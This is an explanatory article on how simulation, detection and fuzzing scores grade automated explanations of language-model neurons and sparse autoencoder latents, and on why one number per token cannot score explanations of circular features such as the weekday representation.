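# Why simulation scoring assumes one activation value per feature, and how geometric explanations could be scored

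## Activations, features and representations shaped like circles and curves

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. A researcher picks a small part of a network, collects passages of text that activate it, and asks a language model to write a short explanation of what the passages have in common. A widely used way to grade the explanation is simulation scoring, in which another language model reads only the explanation and predicts an activation value for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The score measures how closely these predictions follow the true activations. This method suits parts of a network that have one activation value per token. But networks also represent some things, such as the days of the week, as points on a circle or curve, and one number per token may not capture everything in an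 explanation of such a representation.

### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network in turn adds its results to those numbers. The numbers are called activations, and the whole list is an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because of its modest size, the list has 768 numbers. These can be treated as coordinates, so each token at each layer is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space.

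Each layer also computes its own internal lists of numbers. A neuron is one entry in such a list, or one axis of the space in the geometric picture from Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites this as what cast doubt on the early hope that each neuron would represent only one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them along directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference stays small because few of them are present at any one token.

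A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) sets out the calculation in two lines:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

An SAE's encoder turns the activation vector h, which has d entries, into a list z with m entries, where m is usually much larger than d. The decoder then turns z into an approximation of h, written ĥ. Training penalises both reconstruction error and non-zero entries in z, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one token. Each entry of z is a latent, its value is the latent's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is the latent's direction in activation space. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) counts a latent as active when its activation exceeds zero. The SAE therefore approximates h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied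 by its latent's activation.

SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents. That is too many for people to describe by hand, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out, so researchers are interested in automating the descriptions. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but a latent is a unit of the SAE, which is a measuring tool, while a feature is something the network itself represents. Latents and features don't necessarily match one to one.

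### One direction with one strength

Giving each latent a single direction and a single value assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of feature 1, x₁ is its strength, and so on. Researchers can read a feature by measuring how far the vector extends along the feature's direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. When researchers strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about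 the bridge.

What a feature's strength measures depends on the feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes gradable properties such as loudness or redness, where the number tends to follow the degree of the property, from entities such as a particular bridge, where it is closer to how much evidence the input gives for the entity or how salient the entity is for predicting the next token. One number is enough to represent the strength of either kind of feature.

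The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the one-dimensional definition of features as refuted. The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues argue that it is hard to falsify because evidence about one feature in one model reveals little about other features or models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

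In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that the original wording of the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour means that the vectors of features present at the same time add together, and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature becomes more intense. A feature that occupies a plane can behave linearly without being one-dimensional. Olah considers linear behaviour the more fundamental property, which is probably right for most interpretability work. But the one-dimensional claim matters more for simulation scoring, because the method uses a single number per token for each feature.

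### The weekday circle

The best-known feature that breaks the one-value assumption is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) let a feature have any number of dimensions, so its value on an input is a point rather than a single strength. They searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from those latents alone and plotted the resulting points along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most.

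One group in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and one in layer 8 of Mistral 7B represented the days of the week. The points formed seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A statistical test also suggested that the feature doesn't split into simpler parts.

Two numbers describe a point in this plane, a radius r and an angle θ. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, an idealised version puts day k at

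(r cos θ, r sin θ), with θ = 2πk/7,

so that neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. The angle gives the day. The radius behaves like the strength of an ordinary feature: Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component was an "intensity" direction that shows up as the radius in the plane of the next two, and they suggest thinking of the whole object as a cone. This matches Olah's account of how a multi-dimensional feature can still be linear, with intensity moving a point in or out along a ray and a change of meaning moving it to a different angle. "Tuesday" and "Friday" can therefore have the same radius and differ only in the angle.

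Real activations don't form a perfect circle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's weekday activations in three dimensions and found that the loop also bends in the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot hides. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On ordinary web text, the activations for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together, and subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. An angle read directly from a raw activation is therefore likely to be quite noisy.

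A separate question is whether the space between the clumps means anything. Olah suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a truly continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day towards the one before and "very late" towards the one after. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times in Llama, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. They also wrote sentences that hedge between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"). The activations moved inwards, towards the centre, rather than along the arc from one day to the other. At an even split, the radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller than in sentences that committed to one day. The circular arrangement is not in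 dispute, but the evidence now favours seven separate states over a continuous ring, at least for weekdays, which have only seven values.

The circle of months may consist of several one-dimensional features, each detecting one month, that happen to lie in a ring. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call these presence-coding features and contrast them with value-coding features, where the network represents a quantity such as a coordinate or the sine and cosine of an angle. They trained a small autoencoder only on lists of which words occur near each other in Wikipedia articles, and the twelve months came out in a circle. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and giving related words related directions helps a network represent them in limited space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry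 in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically from the same kind of statistics. They also show that it remains when every sentence in which two months appear together is removed, because many other words vary with the season too.

Even if the weekday circle has this origin, the arrangement of the days is a fact about the network, and seven short explanations, one per day, would leave it out.

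An explanation can correctly describe where activations lie without describing how the model computes with them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B stores months in a circle but works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, not by moving round the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February.

### Intrinsic dimension, and whether a curve closes

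Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix, which combines a straight component that grows with the number and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The helix fits well for addition but less well for some other tasks, such as integer division, so it may not be the whole representation.

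Such shapes are called representation manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space on which the values of one concept lie. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. The simplest case is the ordinary one-direction feature, which is a straight ray from the origin.

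A manifold's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it, and the space it lies in can have more dimensions than that. The helix has intrinsic dimension one, because the represented number is enough to locate a point, but the curve spans nine dimensions, one for the straight component and two for each of the four circles. The weekday circle also has intrinsic dimension one, because the angle is enough, but it needs at least a plane to lie in. Counting intensity adds a second number, the radius, just as it adds a number for any feature.

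A straight-line fit can predict a quantity well even when the model represents that quantity along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters since the last line break in text with a fixed line width. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. A straight-line fit still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise between using a separate dimension for each of the 150 counts, which would be wasteful, and using a single straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

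The character count also differs from the weekdays because its curve has two ends, while theirs is closed. Karkada and colleagues distinguish concepts that wrap round, such as calendar months and the colour wheel, from those that do not, such as historical years and number lines. Points on an open curve can be numbered from one end to the other so that neighbours always get neighbouring numbers, but on a closed curve the numbering has to break somewhere. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6 starting with Monday, Sunday is six away from Monday although the two are adjacent on the circle. The correct distance between days j and k is the smaller of |j − k| and 7 − |j − k|. How well a single number can represent position depends far more on whether the curve is closed than on how many dimensions it bends through.

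A two-dimensional plot may not show what kind of curve the activations form. Engels and colleagues presented GPT-2 small's activations for the years of the twentieth century as a third circle, like those for days and months. Modell and colleagues plotted the same activations in three dimensions and saw a winding timeline. The order of the points along it matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99.

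### Presence, position and shape

Modell and colleagues also give a formula that helps to separate what an explanation of such a feature can assert. They write the activation vector for an input x as a sum over features f:

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

The factor ρ_f(x) is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. The vector v_f(x) has length one, and its direction depends on the value the feature takes, such as the day the text names. The manifold is the set of all directions v_f can take. An explanation can include a claim about the factor, the vector and the manifold.

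| Claim | What it states | Example for the weekday feature |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | When the feature is active | "This feature is active on the names of days of the week." |
| Position | Where on the manifold each input lies | "Tuesday lies one seventh of the way round the circle from Monday, and Thursday three sevenths." |
| Shape | How the manifold is laid out | "The seven days form a closed loop in calendar order, with roughly equal gaps." |

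For a one-dimensional feature, v_f never changes, so an explanation can describe only whether the feature is present and how strongly. For the weekday feature, an explanation can also describe position and shape, and it can be right about one of these three properties and silent or wrong about another. "Days of the week" describes presence correctly but leaves out position and shape. The circle has no natural zero, so a claim about position, such as "Tuesday is at 51 degrees", needs a reference point, such as where Monday is. An explanation that described the circle as a continuous clock, with Tuesday evening partway to Wednesday, could place all seven day names correctly and still be wrong about the shape, according to the evidence of Gupta and colleagues.

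## How simulation scoring works and where the single number enters

Simulation scoring predates the discovery of the weekday circle. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to grade explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL was the subject model, the one under study. GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote the explanations, and the simulator, which predicted activations from them.

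### Writing the explanation

According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that most strongly activated a neuron to explain it. The explainer received excerpts as lists of tokens with their activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Strongly activating excerpts worked better than random ones for producing explanations.

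The drawback is that weaker activations go unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that explaining only a neuron's highest activations is not enough. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For one latent, the explanation based on the strongest examples was about buffers that separate or protect things. A sample from the whole range of activations showed that the latent also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy.

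### Predicting a value for each token

The simulator receives the explanation and an excerpt, but not the neuron's activations on that excerpt. In the code that OpenAI released with the paper, the simulator has to produce activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and its prompt includes a warning that most will be 0. The prompt then gives examples from other neurons, each with an explanation and a list of tokens and activations. The code converts each example neuron's positive activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explanation under test and the new excerpt come last.

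The simulator doesn't have to settle on a whole number. For each token, the code takes the probabilities that the simulator gives to the numbers 0 to 10, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates the expected value:

p = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the simulator gives a 10 percent chance to 0, a 70 percent chance to 1 and a 20 percent chance to 2, the predicted activation is 1.1.

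The version that uses the least compute processes a whole excerpt in one pass. The prompt contains the word "unknown" in place of every activation, and the code reads the probability the simulator assigns to each number at that point, without having the simulator generate any text. The simulator's prediction for a token depends on the explanation and the text up to that token, but not on later text or on its predictions for earlier tokens.

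A slower version uses a separate prompt for each token. Another version, which works with models whose providers don't reveal probabilities, has the simulator write a number from 0 to 10 beside each token. All of these versions produce one number per token.

### Correlating the predictions with the true activations

The final step compares the predictions with the neuron's true activations. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a few random excerpts might not activate the neuron being scored at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on "top-and-random" text, which combines the neuron's most strongly activating excerpts with random ones. As Paulo and colleagues point out, this over-represents strong activations, but it gives steadier scores from a small number of excerpts.

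The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and around 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out the version in OpenAI's code, which pools the tokens of all the excerpts into one list. If aᵢ is the true activation of token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens, the score is

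r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

Here is an invented example with ten tokens, for a latent explained as "names of days of the week". The first excerpt activates the latent and the second is random.

| Excerpt | Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | meet | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | on | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Tuesday | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | and | 0 | 0 |
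| 1 | Friday | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | The | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | cat | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | sat | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | down | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 1 and the predictions average 2. The numerator is 70 and the two sums of squares are 42 and 124, so r = 70 / √(42 × 124), or about 0.97. The simulator did not capture the difference between Tuesday and Friday and gave small values to two irrelevant words, but these errors lowered the score very little. With the narrower explanation "the word Tuesday", a simulator that predicted 9 for Tuesday and 0 for everything else would score 0.81.

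Because the formula pools all the tokens, differences between excerpts also affect the score. A simulator that predicted 1 for every word in the first excerpt and 0 for every word in the second would score 0.40 without identifying a single day. Scoring each excerpt separately would avoid this, but the second excerpt would then have no score, because a correlation is undefined when all the values in one list are the same.

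### Results for GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model, and a little over 1,000 of those explanations scored at least 0.8. Chen calculated an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were lower for neurons in deeper layers and in larger subject models, and rose slowly as the explainer model got larger.

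A low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator is weak, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and no short explanation would fit. To test whether a weak simulator was lowering the scores, Chen gave GPT-4's old explanations to Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that chooses among set answers instead of writing text. The average score rose only to 0.197, so the newer simulator did not make up most of the shortfall.

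Latents tend to score higher than neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for latents from Pythia-160M, a small open model, depending on the source of the text. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, which come from a different model and different excerpts. But Paulo and colleagues also found that latents scored significantly higher than neurons, using the scoring methods described below, which need less compute.

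### Where the procedure assumes one number

The assumption enters at three points: the unit under study, the simulator's output and the score.

A neuron or latent has one activation per token. Bills and colleagues also tried explaining arbitrary directions in activation space. They started with a random direction, generated an explanation and a set of predictions for it, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with those predictions. After repeating this, they reached an average explanation score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Each direction still had a single value per token.

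Some methods define their units more broadly. Atkinson and Feucht describe one by Chandan Singh and colleagues that applies to any "text module", which can be a neuron or even a small region of a human brain in a scanner. But a module must turn text into a single continuous number, so one that outputs a point on the weekday circle doesn't qualify.

The simulator assigns probabilities to eleven possible values of one quantity, and the code uses those probabilities to average the values into one prediction. The scale also treats 0 as "inactive", which doesn't suit coordinates on a circle. If Monday is at angle zero, Thursday's horizontal coordinate is about −0.9 times the radius. The minus sign means that Thursday is on the far side of the circle, not that the feature is absent.

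The score is a Pearson correlation, which compares two lists of ordinary numbers token by token. It has no rule for comparing two lists of points.

Changing only one of these doesn't help. Suppose a researcher replaces the latent with the whole weekday plane, so that the true value for each token is a point with two coordinates. The simulator still returns one number, and the researcher has to reduce each point to one number before calculating the correlation. The radius is the natural choice, but it doesn't identify the day.

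If the simulator instead returns an angle as well as a strength, but the unit is still a single latent, the predicted angle can't be checked because the latent has no angle. Changing only the score doesn't help either. If the unit and the simulator each supply one number, a score such as the average distance between predicted and true points is just the average difference between those numbers.

### Why one number was a reasonable choice

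Describing a single neuron or latent with one number per token loses no information, because that number is its entire output on the token. Information is lost only when what needs explaining is spread over several units.

Correlation also avoids a practical problem, which is that activations have no common scale. One neuron might peak at 3 and another at 40, and the explanation gives the simulator no way to know which. Chen shows that this doesn't matter. For any positive number α and any number β,

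r(a, αp + β) = r(a, p).

Adding β shifts every prediction and their average by the same amount, so the differences in the formula stay the same. Multiplying by α makes the top and bottom of the fraction α times larger, so α cancels. The simulator therefore only has to get the relative sizes right. Bills and colleagues calibrated predictions by converting them back into the neuron's own units, and Chen notes that this leaves the score unchanged as long as the fitted line slopes upwards. This holds only for straight-line changes of scale. Squaring every prediction, for example, would usually change the score.

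Independent evidence supports using correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 18 metrics through two basic checks, the missing labels test and the extra labels test. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and two measures of overlap, intersection over union and the F1 score. But those checks concern explanations of individual units, so they can't show whether correlation suits a feature that occupies a plane.

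Atkinson and Feucht report that in other tests by Bills and colleagues, people preferred the explanations with higher scores, and correlation was a reasonable substitute for a test that takes more compute, in which the predicted activations replace the real ones inside the network. A single score between −1 and 1 also makes it easy to rank neurons, layers and explainers. Designing the method around a single number was the natural choice in 2023, when there were hundreds of thousands of neurons to explain and little evidence of circular features in language models.

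### Detection and fuzzing

The main complaint about simulation scoring was its cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that using the open model Llama 70B to score 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each would cost about $3,600 with one-pass simulation and $18,700 with token-by-token simulation. The one-pass version also requires probabilities that providers of the leading closed models don't make available. Detection and fuzzing, two of the replacements that Paulo and colleagues proposed, would cost about $590 and $680. They released both in delphi, an open-source library for explaining and scoring latents.

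Detection and fuzzing save money by testing only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. Because latents are rarely active, most of the variation in a latent's activations is between zero and nonzero values. Paulo and colleagues argue that a prediction with only two values, zero and the latent's average activation when active, could capture most of that variation. They conclude that an explanation should work as a binary classifier, separating text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. The ten-token example supports this, since a simulator that predicted 1 for Tuesday and Friday and 0 for everything else would score 0.98, slightly more than the graded predictions did.

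In detection, the scoring model reads the explanation and a batch of five excerpts, and answers 1 for each excerpt that should activate the latent and 0 for each that should not. In one of the prompt's examples, the explanation is about the tight end position in American football, and the correct answer is 1 for an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

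Fuzzing uses the same format, but some tokens in each excerpt have marks around them, and the question is whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. The answer is 1 when "tight end" is marked, and 0 when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about football coaches.

Chen summarises the answers with balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of activating excerpts answered 1 + share of other excerpts answered 0)

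For fuzzing, the "other" excerpts are non-activating ones with marks placed on some of their tokens. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Scoring model's answer | Correct answer | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A value from 0 to 10 for each token | The activation of each token | Pearson correlation |
| Fuzzing | 1 or 0 for each marked excerpt | Whether the marked tokens activate the latent | Balanced accuracy |
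| Detection | 1 or 0 for each excerpt | Whether any token activates the latent | Balanced accuracy |

In the main tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median latent scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. They drew ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution, from the weakest to the strongest. Strength therefore affected which excerpts they used, but the correct answer was 1 whether the activation was weak or strong.

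Detection and fuzzing keep the assumption of one number per unit and reduce that number to a yes or no. This makes them even less suitable for a feature like the weekday circle, because the answer to "is a day of the week present?" is the same for Tuesday as for Friday.

### Agreement with people, and between the scores

The simpler scores agree with human judgement about as well as simulation does. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 excerpts on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activating tokens. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead could easily be chance, but there is no sign that using yes-or-no answers made the scores agree less with human ratings.

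The raters judged only how well an explanation matched an excerpt. They weren't asked about geometry, such as where "Tuesday" lies in relation to "Friday". A high correlation with their ratings is therefore good evidence that a score reflects when a latent is active, but no evidence about geometry.

The scores also measure different things. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. This makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both depend on identifying particular tokens, while detection depends on identifying the right kind of excerpt. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address was easy, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the latent. Another explanation, about verbs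 that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection because it described the right words but was too vague about their context.

The choice of non-activating excerpts also affects the score. EleutherAI, which developed delphi, warns that these methods are biased toward recall, meaning they favour explanations that cover all the activating text over ones that exclude everything else. For example, if a latent is active only on "Tuesday", the explanation "days of the week" is wrong about the other six days, but random excerpts rarely mention them, so it would still give the right answer almost every time. Paulo and colleagues suggest using text that activates similar latents as counterexamples, which here would mean sentences about Wednesday or Friday.

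Other scores from the same group also depend on whether a latent is active. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict an excerpt, and embedding scoring measures how similar the explanation and excerpt are in meaning. Both use the result to sort excerpts into activating and non-activating. In generation scoring, a model writes new text from the explanation, and the score is the number of passages that activate the latent. Intervention tests, such as the activation swaps in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), instead measure how changing a unit affects the model's behaviour.

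### Scores in use in 2026

None of these methods has replaced the others. Van der Ben and colleagues write that this kind of pipeline underlies most evaluations of SAE interpretability. They compared simulation, detection, fuzzing and a newer score called purity, and found that the choice of text, excerpts and explainer affected the results more than the type of SAE did. For purity, a model labels excerpts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match the concept, and the score depends on whether the best matches have the highest activations. Unlike detection and fuzzing, purity uses the strength of the activation, but still as a single number for each excerpt.

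Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, also offers fuzzing. For its *eleuther_fuzz* score, a model judges from the explanation whether a set of selected tokens should activate the latent. Chen examined fuzzing results stored on the site, some from as recently as March 2026, and found that rules that don't use the explanation could outscore the language models. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for comparing SAEs, uses detection.

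Chen's simulation experiments from October 2026 closely follow the 2023 design. For each token, Jev assigns probabilities to ten ordered levels of activation. The prediction is the expected level, and the score is the pooled Pearson correlation.

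## Why one number cannot credit an angle on a circle

To run the simulation score on the weekday circle, a researcher first has to turn each point in the plane into one number. The obvious choices are the point's distance from the centre, its position along one axis, and its angle. The table gives all three for the idealised circle, which has radius 1 and non-weekday tokens at its centre.

| Day | Day number | Angle | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Distance from centre |
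|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Friday | 4 | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 | 1 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 | 1 |
| Sunday | 6 | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1 |

### Distance from the centre

The distance is 1 for every name of a day of the week and 0 for every other token. If the explanation is "names of days of the week", and the simulator predicts the same positive value for all seven names and 0 for everything else, the score is exactly 1, the maximum. Adding "arranged in calendar order around a circle" makes the explanation more informative, while adding "arranged in alphabetical order around a circle" makes it false. The score stays at 1 in both cases because the predictions don't change.

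Restricting the test to weekday names doesn't help. All the true values would then be equal, and the correlation would be undefined.

In real activations the distance from the circle's center varies somewhat, such as when a sentence hedges between two days, so an explanation could score slightly higher by describing when a weekday is represented more strongly. That description still wouldn't specify where Tuesday is on the circle relative to Friday.

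Still, a good reason to choose distance is that it doesn't depend on which coordinates an autoencoder happens to learn. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on image models, using small blocks of directions as units instead of single directions. The coordinates inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them gives an equally good description of the same activations. The length of the block's vector stays the same under any rotation.

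A number that stays the same under every rotation, such as a vector's length, can't identify an angle on a circle. Some rotation moves Monday's point to Friday's, so both points must get the same number. Fel and colleagues therefore use the length only to show where a concept is present, and read its position from the coordinates.

### Position along one axis

The horizontal position differs between days. Suppose an explanation gets the circle, the order and the spacing right, but places every day too far round by an angle φ. The true position for day k is cos θ, where θ = 2πk/7, and the predicted position is cos(θ + φ).

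The seven points balance around the centre, so the true values and the predictions both average zero. The correlation is then

r = Σ cos θ cos(θ + φ) / √[ Σ cos² θ × Σ cos²(θ + φ) ]

where each sum runs over the seven days. The product in the numerator can be rewritten as

cos θ cos(θ + φ) = ½ [cos φ + cos(2θ + φ)].

The doubled angles are also evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. That leaves 7/2 × cos φ in the numerator. By the same argument each sum of squares is 7/2, and so

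r = cos φ.

An explanation scores 0.62 if it is off by one day, −0.22 if it is off by two, and −0.90 if it is off by three. Other tokens don't affect the score, because their true and predicted values are both 0 and add nothing to the sums.

If an explanation describes the circle perfectly but omits the starting point, the simulator must guess which of the seven days it is. Averaged over the seven possible starting days, the score is exactly zero. Assigning equal probability to each starting day would not help, because the simulator's expected value would then be 0 for every day and the correlation would be undefined.

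A starting point stated in the explanation would be arbitrary, because the angle between Monday and the axis depends on which axis the researcher picked, and nothing in an evenly spaced circle favours one axis over another. Principal component analysis can't identify a preferred axis either. The sum of squares is 7/2 whatever φ is, so the points vary equally in every direction. On a real, slightly uneven circle, the analysis would return an axis determined by the unevenness.

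Even with the axis fixed, a high score doesn't show that the explanation got the circle right. Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday, so an explanation that ran the days backwards from Monday would score 1. So would an explanation that doesn't mention a circle, such as "highest for Monday, fairly high for Tuesday and Sunday, slightly negative for Wednesday and Saturday, lowest for Thursday and Friday", if the simulator turned those words into the right numbers.

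Scoring the vertical axis as well would catch the reversed order, because every vertical position would have the wrong sign. It wouldn't fix the problem with the starting point. The correlation on the vertical axis is also cos φ, so averaging the two scores gives cos φ again.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) labelled spaces one axis at a time in *From Directions to Regions*. They divided the activation space of two language models into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation. For a sample of regions, they collected the 12 contexts with the highest coordinate along each direction and the 12 with the lowest, and had GPT-5-mini label the two ends separately because the choice of positive end is arbitrary. They point out that the directions are fixed only up to a rotation, and they treat the whole subspace as the meaningful object.

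On the weekday circle, this procedure would label one end of the horizontal axis with Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the other end with Thursday and Friday. If the axes were rotated a quarter turn, the labels would be Tuesday and Wednesday at one end and Saturday and Sunday at the other. All of these labels are accurate, but none of them describes the circle.

Separate axes are enough for the two-dimensional features that Engels and colleagues call reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They suggest latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent parts, and dog breeds, with one axis per breed, as an example of parts that never occur together. Once a researcher has found the right rotation, each part can have its own explanation and simulation score.

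The weekday feature seems to be irreducible. Engels and colleagues rotated the plane through a range of angles and estimated how much knowing the first coordinate helps predict the second at each angle. Even at the angle where the two coordinates were least dependent, they were more dependent than in typical groups of latents. The reason can be seen on an ideal circle, where a horizontal position of 0.62 leaves only Tuesday and Sunday, so the vertical position must be 0.78 or −0.78.

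### The angle as a number

The angle at least identifies the day. Using the day numbers 0 to 6 gives the same correlation as using the angles, because correlation ignores scale.

Suppose again that the explanation is right except that it places every day one step too far around the circle. The true values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 0. Both lists average 3, and in each list the squared differences from that average add up to 28. The products of the differences add up to 16 for Monday to Saturday and are −9 for Sunday, a total of 7, so the score is 7/28, or 0.25.

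If an explanation is off by one day, every day is wrong by the same amount on the circle. On the number line, six days are off by 1 and Sunday is off by 6. Without Sunday, the score would be 1. In general, an explanation that is off by s days scores 1 − s(7 − s)/8.

| Error in the starting point | Distance | One axis | Day number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One day | 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
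| Two days | 1 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Three days | 1 | −0.90 | −0.50 |

The score also depends on where the numbering starts. An explanation that is right about six days but places Sunday at Monday's position scores 0.40 if the week starts on Monday, because the true value for Sunday is 6 and the prediction is 0. The same explanation of the same network scores 0.99 if the week starts on Sunday, because the true value is then 0 and the prediction is 1.

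The simulator's averaging step causes another error. OpenAI's code turns the simulator's probabilities into an expected value, which makes sense for strengths but not for angles. If the simulator assigns equal probability to Sunday's position (6) and Monday's (0), the expected value is 3, which is Thursday, on the opposite side of the circle from both.

There is also no number left for tokens that aren't weekdays, because zero already means Monday. The researcher would have to leave those tokens out and score separately whether a token is a weekday.

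### Why a cleverer formula does not help

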